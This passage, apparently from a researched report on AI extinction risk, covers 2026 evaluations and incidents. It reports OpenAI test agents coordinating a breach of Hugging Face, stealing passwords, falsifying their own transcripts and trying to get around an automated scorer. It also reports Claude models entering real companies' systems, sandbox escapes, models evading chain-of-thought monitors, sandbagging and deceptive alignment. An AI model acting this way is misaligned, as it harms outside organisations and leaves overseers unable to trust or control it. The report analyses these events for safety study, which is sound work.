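More recently, Anthropic tested a related behaviour by placing models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep software away from other systems. Most of the tasks had no solution inside the sandbox. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside it in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). This fall is good news about what the models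 are inclined to do, but it is not evidence that they have become less able to get out. Anthropic describes Mythos 5.2 as its most capable model for cybersecurity engineering.

There is little evidence on physical self-sufficiency because AI systems have so little of it to measure. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports "substantial progress on robotics evaluations" and says that the company's models designed three working electronic devices from scratch. Business Today lists them as a voice-assistant hub, a speakerphone and a handheld virtual pet, and adds that the company Diode supported the manufacturing. Designing such devices is a useful engineering skill, but people and their factories still had to build them.

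No test measures whether an AI could find and kill the last isolated communities. The closest evidence, which is indirect, is that the AI systems of late 2026 depend on people even for electricity.

| Ability | Latest reading | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Carry out a long plan | Horizon of at least 16 hours at 50% success; one eight-day software project | Months or years of reliable work against opposition |
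| 2. Hide purpose and actions | Models fabricate records and omit problems within single jobs | Consistent deception of many organisations over a long period |
| 3. Recruit or deceive helpers | AI content can match human writing in experiments | Keeping people at work on a secret project until it succeeds |
| 4. Control dangerous physical systems | GPT-6.2 Astra took over a hardened simulated network in 12 of 12 runs | Active defenders, then control of the machinery itself |
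| 5. Solve the scientific problems | CB-1 reached, CB-2 not; expert plans score at most 3 out of 10 for feasibility | Workable new designs and the experiments to test them |
| 6. Survive attempts to shut it down | Many component skills of self-replication in 2025 | Lasting copies that survive a determined search |
| 7. Reach every survivor | No measurement | Physical reach across the whole world |
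| 8. Run without people | Designs for small devices that people manufacture | Power, repairs and chip production without human labour |

### What the developers' ratings rest on

Anthropic also gives its models an overall rating for the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (unintended goals). It rated this risk "very low" for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, "low" for Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 in September, and "low" for Mythos 5.2 in November. These ratings have no numbers attached and cover catastrophic harm in general, so nobody can convert them into a probability of extinction.

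Anthropic said it raised the rating from "very low" to "low" because it had become more uncertain after models misbehaved in cybersecurity evaluations, incidents the next section covers. The change did not come from a test in which a model reached a new level of ability, so the rating depends heavily on what Anthropic believes about its models' inclinations and its own safeguards.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that is, to be good at acting without anyone noticing. It rates the expected harm as low both for misalignment Anthropic already knows about and for unknown misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. It considers it very unlikely that a model has severe misalignment that is both unknown and "pervasive", meaning present in nearly everything the model does. It also argues that monitoring and other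 safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if one of these judgments were wrong.

The most important of these claims is the one about unknown pervasive misalignment, since a model that consistently worked against its developers would be the most dangerous. Anthropic supports it with four lines of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments that deliberately trained models to be misaligned, the training the current models received, and direct tests of the models' behaviour. Anthropic judges that two of these lines make such misalignment "unlikely" and two make it "somewhat unlikely", and its overall judgment, "very unlikely", is stronger than any of the four.

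That is reasonable if the lines of evidence are largely independent, because several moderately reliable sources can together justify more confidence than any one of them. Their agreement means much less if they all depend on observing how models behave under study. If models had learned to behave well whenever they seemed to be observed, both the tests of current models and the good record of earlier ones would be less reassuring. Anthropic lists as a limitation of the argument that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. It also describes its safeguards against unknown pervasive misalignment as only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe, a weaker claim than it makes for most of the less severe kinds of misalignment.

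OpenAI's "Critical" label refers to what a model could do in cybersecurity without safeguards, whereas Anthropic's "low" is a judgment of the risk that remains after considering the model's inclinations and safeguards. So a model could be extremely capable at computer attacks and still be rated low for misalignment risk. thezvi tentatively accepts the "low" rating for Mythos 5.2, but complains that such decisions rest on "vibes" because Anthropic does not say which result would have pushed the model over a threshold.

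### How much a failed test can hide

A model that passes a test has the ability, at least under those conditions, but failing doesn't prove that a model lacks it, because the testers may have given it poor tools, too little time or a reason to hold back.

AISI's report calls its Zero Energy results "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). AISI says that better tools, a larger budget or a person guiding the agent could have improved them. A test is saturated once a model passes it nearly every time, because it can no longer be used to distinguish a strong model from a much stronger one. Zero Energy was saturated the first time AISI used it. The institute had spent five months on the test and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest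 cybersecurity test in five hours*. That prediction was wrong, which is a reason for caution when experts say that some other ability is safely out of reach.

Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested. OpenAI says that each generation is better than the last at noticing synthetic data, odd responses from simulated tools, and obstacles that look designed to provoke bad behaviour. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 expressed suspicion that they were under evaluation more often than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic admits that this makes their behaviour outside tests harder to predict.

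Six AI models did worse on a test of whether an AI respects warnings than in similar situations from real use, according to a study that two OpenAI researchers, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, published in November 2026. The gap ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. This is the reverse of the obvious fear, that a model behaves better when it thinks someone is watching. The models wrote in their reasoning that they were under evaluation in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of cases from real use.

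Success seems to have depended on what the model thought the test was for. It succeeded 61.3% of the time when it correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in its material, presumably because it mistook a genuine warning for a trick. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could only roughly match test cases with real ones, and that six models are a small sample.

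In this case the test made the models look less safe than they were, but a different test could make them look safer or less capable than they are. In *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Kumari explains how a model might "sandbag", or deliberately do worse than it can. It might be instructed to, or it might choose to, for example to improve its chances of release or reduce monitoring. Nobody has shown that this explains the weak biology results of current models. But GPT-6.2 Astra scored slightly worse than its predecessor on some of the easier biology tests, and thezvi worried that sandbagging could be the reason, though an ordinary fluctuation would look the same.

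Developers can look for sandbagging in a model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering. This check is becoming less dependable. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor this way than GPT-5.6 Sol, and that GPT-6.2 Astra was even better at evading monitoring in some tests. Even so, thezvi thinks monitors that see both a model's reasoning and its actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape, though he expects this to change.

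Most of the published results also come from companies that want to sell the models. The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила GPT‑6 Astra* reports that OpenAI recreated the circumstances of one of the 2026 incidents and found that GPT-6 Astra never exceeded its authority, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, OpenAI found about half as many signs of serious misalignment in Astra as in Sol. These results are encouraging, but OpenAI designed the tests, ran them and decided what counted as a failure. It also had good reason to train against a repeat of the incident it recreated, so the perfect score may be weak evidence of how Astra would behave in a new situation.

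The companies' evidence deserves some weight. OpenAI disclosed that its newer models were harder to monitor, and Anthropic worsened its own risk rating, which suggests that they don't publish only to reassure customers. Outsiders also check part of the work. AISI, METR and the company Frontier Design tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release. Others can examine only the documents. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, produced by a Norwegian research centre, set out to assess how transparent and verifiable Anthropic's reporting was, without testing the models.

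Public results can also lag behind the most capable systems. People who ask what "today's AI" can do are usually asking about a system that its developer finished months ago. In November, METR reported on a model that Anthropic was using internally but had not released. METR estimated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's own AI research by a factor of about 1.9 (see the section on warning time).

These doubts apply to some abilities much more than to others. A model might conceal its skill at deception or biology, or testers might fail to bring it out. But it could not conceal the robots, chip factories and self-maintaining power stations it would need to outlive humanity, because people would be able to see them. So it is very unlikely that any AI system of late 2026 could kill everyone by itself and keep running, even if it is far cleverer than its test results suggest. This argument is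 less reassuring about a person who uses AI to make a weapon, because that person can do the physical work, may have a laboratory, and doesn't need the AI to survive afterwards.

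## What do the 2026 incidents with unauthorized AI agents show?

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, without being told to. Within weeks, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that agents in their own tests had also targeted real organisations. These cases show what agents did to real targets rather than ones set up for a test.

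An AI acting by itself could cause extinction only if it had a tendency to exceed its instructions, the ability to do harm, and the ability to withstand the human response. The incidents need checking for each of these separately, because a model can readily break rules but be bad at causing harm, or be dangerous but easy to stop.

### The Hugging Face breach

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model must use a specified flaw to break into software and retrieve a hidden string, called a flag, as proof. In its technical report of August 26, OpenAI attributes the incident to a rare combination of impossible tasks, very persistent models, and messages between agents. The test has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and did not intend to release, and the rest ran on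 GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the fullest account of the agents' behaviour. Its three authors, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI reading transcripts. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. But the agents all installed software through the same internal service, and on July 8 some of them discovered that they could leave each other notes there. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had used the service to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files.

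The agents divided the work, agreed on who controlled shared tools, and asked one another to hold off on risky steps. One agent with an unusually large budget sent roughly 10% of all assignments while it was active. Some agents ran experiments that would probably ruin their own attempts at the task, because the results would help the others. But the cooperation sometimes broke down. One agent proposed a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead when none came.

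Within hours the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They didn't simply submit it, because they had read the published ExploitGym paper and concluded that an automated scorer would check their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to get around this check, which OpenAI was not running.

According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could get a passing score. An automated analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour found this interest in the reasoning of 97. OpenAI puts more weight on a simpler motive, finding answers online that would pass. Of the 100 agents, 89 showed an interest in solutions or in other agents' past attempts.

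On July 11 an agent found a way to extract data from Hugging Face's servers, and over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board soon joined in. About 700 took part in all. In under 13 hours they went from running commands on one machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. They took passwords, some private data and four private collections of source code.

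Many agents recognised that this was outside their task. One acknowledged this and then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Ethical objections occasionally changed what agents did. One agent refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access because it regarded this as manipulating a real person. But a search of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did so.

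### Who noticed, and when

According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs. In May an internal team saw agents using an earlier message board and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 a security alert led staff to another test whose agents were using such a board, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. The agents then overloaded the shared service, which failed on July 4. Staff discovered that agents had gained administrator access to it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, blocked the flaw and restarted its cyber tests on July 7. By the next day agents had reached the internet by another route and set up a new message board.

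Hugging Face detected the attack itself. It cut off the agents on July 13 and disclosed the breach on July 16 without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On July 19, agents attacked OpenAI's internal systems and set off an alert. While investigating, OpenAI connected its agents to the breach on July 20, a week after they had lost access. OpenAI claims that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

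Much of the attack had died down before Hugging Face revoked the agents' access. A large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on July 12, for reasons that Wijk and colleagues could not establish. All 11 agents that their analysis identified as the main coordinators had stopped by then. Some of the agents still running at the cutoff treated the loss of access as a technical fault. One reasoned that the service was probably overloaded and decided to wait until it recovered.

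Parts of this account are less certain than others. The investigators had too much material to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, even though it was one of the models involved. They noticed no lies in its analysis but could not rule them out. The transcripts were not fully reliable either, because in about 7% of them agents had falsified the record of some of their own commands. Every case the investigators found was a small trial of falsifying records, aimed at the automated scorer. OpenAI writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors see, which is hard to reconcile with the falsified transcripts unless the two accounts refer to different logs.

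### The cases at Anthropic and AISI

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs in which a model might have reached the internet. On July 30, Anthropic announced in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. Tarre's *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* (2026) reports that the breaches occurred in six of the runs. In each case, the instructions described a simulated environment with no internet access, but an outside company's test environment was misconfigured and the models could reach the internet.

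A model is not disobeying anyone when it attacks a target it has good reason to think is fictional. Its behaviour after it finds evidence that the target is real is more informative, and the three Claude models differed in this, as Paganini (2026) reports in *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations*. These cases are therefore weaker evidence of a tendency to break rules than the Hugging Face breach is. They are more worrying as evidence about detection, since two of the three organisations had not noticed the breaches, according to Chan's *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (2026). OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated summary in an incident database, dates the breaches to between April and July.

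AISI, in contrast, deliberately gave its agents open access to the internet and disabled some of their safety filters, according to its *Incident Report*. Willison (2026) quotes the institute's technical paper, which covers 122 runs of two cyber challenges between July 25 and 28. Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. All 19 actions failed, and AISI knows of no resulting harm. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* adds that the actions came from 10 of the 122 runs, and that Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

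Nobody had explicitly told the agents what they were not allowed to do online. Pinsent Masons lists this among the possible causes AISI identified. It makes some, but not all, of the behaviour easier to excuse. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* quotes AISI as finding "signs of novel, potentially deceptive behaviours", with a severity it had not anticipated. AISI noticed unusual data leaving its systems on July 28 and ended the tests.

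Agents misbehaved in about 8% of AISI's runs but in one in 23,500 of the runs Anthropic reviewed. AISI's agents always had an internet connection, while presumably few of Anthropic's runs offered a real way out, so the gap does not mean that AISI found a tendency almost 2,000 times as strong. Neither figure is an estimate of how often an agent doing ordinary office work would attack a stranger's computer.

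### What the incidents support and what they leave untested

| Case | Exceeding instructions | Harm to others | Human response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Hundreds of agents joined an attack that many recognised as out of bounds | Administrator-level access, stolen passwords and data | Hugging Face cut off the agents within three days |
| Anthropic | Models entered real systems that their instructions had described as simulated | Unauthorised access to three organisations | Two organisations noticed nothing; Anthropic found out afterwards |
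| AISI | 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs | None known, since the attempts failed | AISI noticed unusual data transfers and ended the tests |

The incidents most strongly support the claim that agents tend to exceed their instructions, and OpenAI has traced part of this tendency to training. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without access to the original. It found a way to copy the original instead, and the training system rewarded it for a correct answer. OpenAI also found that attempts to probe off-limits infrastructure became more common during one of the research model's training runs. An impossible test may have given the agents a reason to cheat, but they had already learned in training that cheating could be rewarded.

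The evidence on harm is also substantial, though it covers only computers. Hugging Face was a working company with security staff, whereas the cyber tests in the previous section had no active defenders. The agents got past the company's protections, stole data and caused a lot of repair work before the staff stopped them. But they did not kill or injure anyone, and the incident did not test whether they could have taken over a laboratory, a weapon or a power station.

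Whether agents could withstand a determined response remains largely untested. The most worrying evidence is that OpenAI's repairs in early July held for less than two days, and that on July 19 agents running on a different model found material left behind by earlier agents and used it to regain administrator access. A clean-up can therefore fail even if no agent survives it. In both cases, however, OpenAI was still launching new agents on the same kind of test, and the attacks ended when it blocked the test and shut down the models.

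OpenAI's report describes no attempt by the agents to copy their weights to computers outside the company. This is mildly reassuring about their aims, but it is much weaker evidence about their abilities, since a copy elsewhere would not have helped them pass ExploitGym.

### Early loss of control, or badly configured tests?

None of these cases was a loss of control under the strict definition in the International AI Safety Report, because people regained control without extreme difficulty. The Hugging Face breach was one under the broader definition of Uuk and colleagues, because OpenAI could neither predict nor steer its agents and for days did not know what they had done. Much of the disagreement is about how to define loss of control, and the rest is about whether the tests or the models mainly caused the incidents.

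People who blame the tests can point to missing safeguards, impossible tasks and an internet connection that should not have been there. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI later found that the rate at which its models compromised infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software it uses in its products.

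This reading does not easily explain the agents that recognised the limits of their task and carried on. OpenAI itself calls their actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, so the problem is not confined to one company's mistakes. The claim that people contained every case is also too generous. Two of the three organisations that Claude models broke into had not noticed, and most of the Hugging Face attackers stopped before anyone is known to have acted against them.

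The two explanations are largely compatible. Bad configuration made it possible for the agents to act without authorization, and training had made them more likely to do so. This was a real failure of alignment, but the agents were trying to pass a test, and nothing in the transcripts points to a plan to escape human control. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often reasoned about how to get around automated checks, but saw only rare, weak signs of agents trying to avoid detection by humans. They add that their searches could have missed a few stronger cases.

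If the tests were mainly to blame, such incidents should become rare once developers set solvable tasks, state the limits clearly and keep safeguards on, even as the models improve. GPT-6 Astra's perfect record when OpenAI recreated one of the incidents is weak evidence for this explanation. The case for the loss-of-control reading would be much stronger if agents broke out while doing ordinary, solvable work with safeguards on, and stronger still if they hid from investigators or looked for new computers to run on after being ordered to stop.

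Wijk and colleagues did not examine whether the agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances, or how training produced their behaviour, because both questions were outside the agreed scope. METR wants developers to investigate the motives behind serious incidents and how those motives arose, preferably with independent researchers.

### How the developers responded

By July 23, OpenAI had shut down all work with the family of research models except for one version, which it found and stopped six days later. On July 25 it halted training of the model that had led the attack. It also restricted network access, expanded its monitoring of models' reasoning, and gave on-call staff the power to end an experiment. OpenAI now expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. This is a clear change from June, when staff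 saw what the agents were doing and let the test continue.

Longer pauses followed. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) that OpenAI had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. The OECD reported that Anthropic also temporarily halted some training and reorganised its safety work. Such incidents were also part of why Anthropic later raised its misalignment risk rating.

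The new controls at OpenAI did not prevent another escape. On September 20, an agent in a training run got past a network restriction and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run and announced a wider pause in training its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

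These decisions show that OpenAI took the problem seriously enough to delay a product, but they reveal very little about extinction risk. A company whose agents break into other people's computers faces lawsuits, angry customers and government inquiries, and an agent that ignores the limits of its task is a defective product. The company would therefore have good reason to pause even if it thought the chance of extinction was zero. A model can also fail a test of staying within its authority without having any of the physical abilities needed to kill everyone.

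The pauses confirm that developers can still stop their most capable systems and are sometimes willing to. But the pauses were short, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The episode therefore doesn't show whether a company would keep a profitable model switched off for years, or whether it could if hospitals, banks and governments had come to depend on it.

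## How much warning would there be before AI could cause extinction?

People are more likely to notice in time that AI is becoming able to cause extinction if the abilities it still lacks arrive slowly and visibly. Warning time is the time between a sign that people could reasonably act on and the point when acting no longer helps. Six months is plenty of time to disconnect a data centre but very little to negotiate a treaty.

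### Why there might be little warning

Warning could be short if AI helps to build its own successors. A developer can use its newest model to write code, run experiments and suggest improvements to the next model, which then does the same work better. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, predicted in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that AI would enter the loop within two to ten years and come out of it able to do things that people today assume it cannot. The group now seems to expect this sooner. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a November 2026 update from the project titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

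The new abilities would first appear inside a company, where staff may use a model for months before outsiders can test it. Suppose a dangerous ability is two years away at the present pace of research, and outsiders learn what a new model can do three months after its developer does. That delay takes up an eighth of the warning time. If AI then makes research ten times as fast, the dangerous ability arrives in about ten weeks, before outsiders learn what the previous model can do.

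The tests might also be falsely reassuring. If a model had goals its developers would reject, and could tell that they were able to retrain it or shut it down, behaving well would serve those goals until it was strong enough to resist. Researchers call this deceptive alignment. The model's test results would look reassuring until developers could no longer correct it.

So fast research shortens the time between the first sign of danger and the danger itself, secrecy delays that sign, and deception may remove it. Someone who doubts one of these can still expect a short warning. But the catastrophe itself would be the first clear sign only if the deception fooled everyone who was looking for it.

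### Why the danger might be slow and visible

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect a much slower process. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products and adopting those products. They think most benefits and risks come from adoption, which would remain slow even if research became extremely fast. Organisations that use software to predict crime or insurance losses, for example, mostly rely on simple, decades-old statistical methods. They have good reason to be cautious. A tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in its developer's checks but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

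The two also reject the idea that AI would have sudden effects once it reached some level of ability. Many people treat artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually meaning AI that matches or outperforms people at most tasks, as such a level. *AGI is not a milestone*, an essay from May 2025, distinguishes a system's capability (how well it solves given tasks) from its power (how much it can change its surroundings), which depends on what people let it do.

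On this view, smaller failures would come first. An organisation would trust a system with important decisions only after it had performed well on less important ones. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owner would shut it down and its makers would redesign it. Failures can also lead to new rules. After automated trading apparently contributed to the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, regulators introduced measures that halt trading when prices move too sharply.

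The two see deception as an engineering problem. Developers can examine a model's internals, use other AI systems to look for deception, and add safeguards outside the model that work even if it is misaligned.

Their own comparison of cars with social media shows where this reasoning is weakest. When a car fails, people can usually identify the cause, and the manufacturer's reputation suffers at once. It is much harder to establish what harm social media has caused, and regulators have been slow to act. A small AI disaster might therefore prompt little response if people could not agree on its cause.

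### How the two arguments compare

The AI Futures Project replies that the most eager users determine the speed of adoption, so hospitals' caution matters little. It cites surveys in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Its forecast depends mainly on adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces. AI companies face few rules about using their own models and know better than anyone how to use them. The project also denies that its forecast requires a sudden jump, since growth can be continuous and still too fast for institutions to keep up.

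The reply is strong on research inside AI companies, because caution in hospitals doesn't slow that research. Its figures on doctors and lawyers are much weaker evidence. They show that people readily consult AI, not that they give it control, since a doctor who asks a chatbot to check a treatment plan can ignore the answer. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, although its use accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

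The amount of warning also depends on how AI would cause extinction. An AI could not hide the robots, power stations and chip factories it would need to outlive humanity, and the AI Futures Project accepts that adoption faces more barriers in industry than in offices. People would therefore have warning, though they might still fail to object, especially if the machines were making them rich. By contrast, someone using AI to design a pathogen would need a laboratory and a capable model, but would not need anyone else to adopt AI. The slow adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor expect would therefore give much less protection against this. They would put the main defences where people buy and screen the materials for biological weapons.

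Early tests in less important work would catch a clumsy system and perhaps a reckless one, but might miss a system that could tell a trial from real use. Even clumsy systems sometimes reach the public. The AI Futures Project gives the example of the chatbot Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler" after an update. Its owner took it down briefly and then returned it to service, and millions of people went on consulting it. The project considers monitoring and similar controls valuable while AI is close to human level, but expects them to fail against systems far more capable than people. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether developers can get better at detecting deception faster than models get better at deceiving.

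The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face gives some support to each side. It was visible, killed nobody and led OpenAI to tighten its controls, much as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But the response to the earlier warning signs was late and incomplete.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

AI already does a substantial part of building AI. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its research and development its models carry out. Claude "led" 26% of this work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic reported these figures itself and used its own models to produce the ratings. It also said it had found no sustained doubling in its pace of progress.

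These two findings are compatible. If the 26% referred to working time, and AI did that part instantly while the other 74% took as long as before, the whole job would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). AI can also help with work it does not lead, which may partly explain why METR's outside estimate in November was higher, at about 1.9 times. At that speed, a year of research takes a little over six months.

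OpenAI announced on September 6 that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The claim rests on OpenAI's own measurements. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully still needed human intervention. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

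Independent evidence is less favorable to the models. Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), gave agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded in August that AI agents "can't yet do open-ended AI research". Two cases are too few to establish a success rate, but they suggest research judgment is improving more slowly than engineering skill.

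For warning time, it matters a great deal whether the loop can keep accelerating by itself. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out the condition for this. Their model follows algorithmic efficiency, which rises as developers need less computing power to reach a given level of ability. By one measure, the computing needed to match GPT-2, a model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. In simplified notation, the strength of the feedback is

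*F* = *a* + *b* × *c*.

Here *a* is the percentage by which the rate of new improvements changes directly when efficiency rises by 1%. It is usually well below 1 in other industries, because good ideas become harder to find. Efficiency also affects the rate indirectly, through AI itself. A 1% rise in efficiency makes models *c*% more capable, and each 1% rise in their capability speeds up new improvements by *b*%.

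If *F* is above 1, progress keeps accelerating even without more researchers or computer chips. If *F* is exactly 1, progress continues at a steady percentage rate, and if it is below 1, progress gradually slows. With the invented values *a* = 0.4, *b* = 0.8 and *c* = 0.5, *F* is 0.8, so progress slows. If AI becomes more useful in research and *b* rises to 1.4, *F* becomes 1.1 and progress keeps accelerating. A fairly small change in one number can therefore determine whether progress slows or accelerates.

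Cunningham and colleagues then made a rough estimate from existing data. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. A self-sustaining acceleration would require each additional point to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They estimate that each point has raised it by about 9% since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, productivity would grow by a factor of 2.4 at 9% per point, compared with 4 at 15%.

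So the loop does not yet seem strong enough to sustain itself, but the estimate is very uncertain. It is based on reports of how much AI helps engineers, and that effect has recently been growing. Cunningham and colleagues do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. METR's figure of 1.9 does not settle whether the loop can sustain itself, since research could run at almost twice its old speed while each further improvement in AI added too little to keep the acceleration going.

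Scarce computing power could also slow the loop, as could waiting for new data or for people to choose which ideas are worth pursuing. Cunningham and colleagues add that progress might be "narrow", with AI becoming much better at improving AI software but only slightly better at other work. In that case, the laboratory work needed for a new weapon might remain slow and difficult, which would lengthen the warning. But an acceleration that eventually stalled might still last long enough to produce several dangerous abilities.

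Some of the people closest to this research take the possibility of runaway progress seriously. Hinton, Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic co-wrote *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). Their involvement makes it harder to dismiss the question as outside speculation, although it is not evidence that an intelligence explosion has begun.

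### Capability thresholds as alarms

Capability thresholds are meant to show clearly when gradual change calls for stronger safeguards. A threshold works as a warning only if the developer keeps it fixed, tests can detect when a model crosses it, and someone responds.

OpenAI's "Critical" cybersecurity rating for GPT-6 Astra was an alarm that at least partly worked. It changed the terms of the release but did not prevent it.

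A developer can also avoid triggering a warning threshold by redefining it. Suppose a company promises stronger safeguards once its AI can do the work of a junior researcher. As its models approach that level, the company might add a requirement that they do the work without supervision, or that the company's overall progress double. Either change could be reasonable, because the first definition was vague and the company has since learned more. But outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the company had improved the threshold or avoided it.

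Keeping the threshold but weakening the promised response has a similar effect. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported in February that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, Anthropic would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. A company is understandably reluctant to stop alone while its rivals continue, but this condition makes a warning least likely to lead to a pause when the race is closest.

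Warnings can also fail because nobody can measure the relevant ability. Once a test is too easy, as AISI's hardest cyber range already is, a developer has to either assume the model has crossed the threshold or rely on judgment.

Research speed is particularly hard to use as a warning sign. If a developer set the threshold at a sustained doubling of its pace, an estimate of 1.9 times the earlier pace could fall short only because of measurement error. It would also take months of data to distinguish a lasting change from a few good weeks, and during those months the faster research would already be producing more capable models.

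Cunningham and colleagues want AI companies to publish better measurements: how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between people, data and computing, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. *AGI is not a milestone* doubts that runaway self-improvement will happen, but also calls for early warning systems in case it does. People can therefore agree on what to monitor even if they disagree about how fast AI will progress.

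### Which signs would change people's minds?

A useful warning sign should change the estimates of people who understand the subject. To find such signs, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts on AI or existential risk and three superforecasters for *Conditional Trees*, a study for the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI). Each interviewee gave a probability that by 2100 AI would cause extinction, defined as fewer than 5,000 people remaining alive. They then named events that were reasonably likely, usually at least 10%, and would considerably change that estimate.

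The researchers turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions with precise conditions. Eight superforecasters who were sceptical of the risk rated each one in about a minute, and the team used these and other quick ratings to choose questions for closer study. The same superforecasters then spent around 20 minutes on each selected question, and eleven experts who were worried about the risk each answered a few of them.

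The study scored questions by their value of information, which is how much a person expects to learn from the answer. Suppose someone puts the risk of extinction at 10%. An event with a 50% chance of happening would be very informative if it would raise this to 15% and its absence would lower it to 5%, because the estimate moves by five percentage points either way. An event that would raise the risk to 50% but has only a 1% chance of happening is worth less. It would probably not happen, and the estimate would then barely change. (The study used a more technical measure than percentage points, but the principle is the same.)

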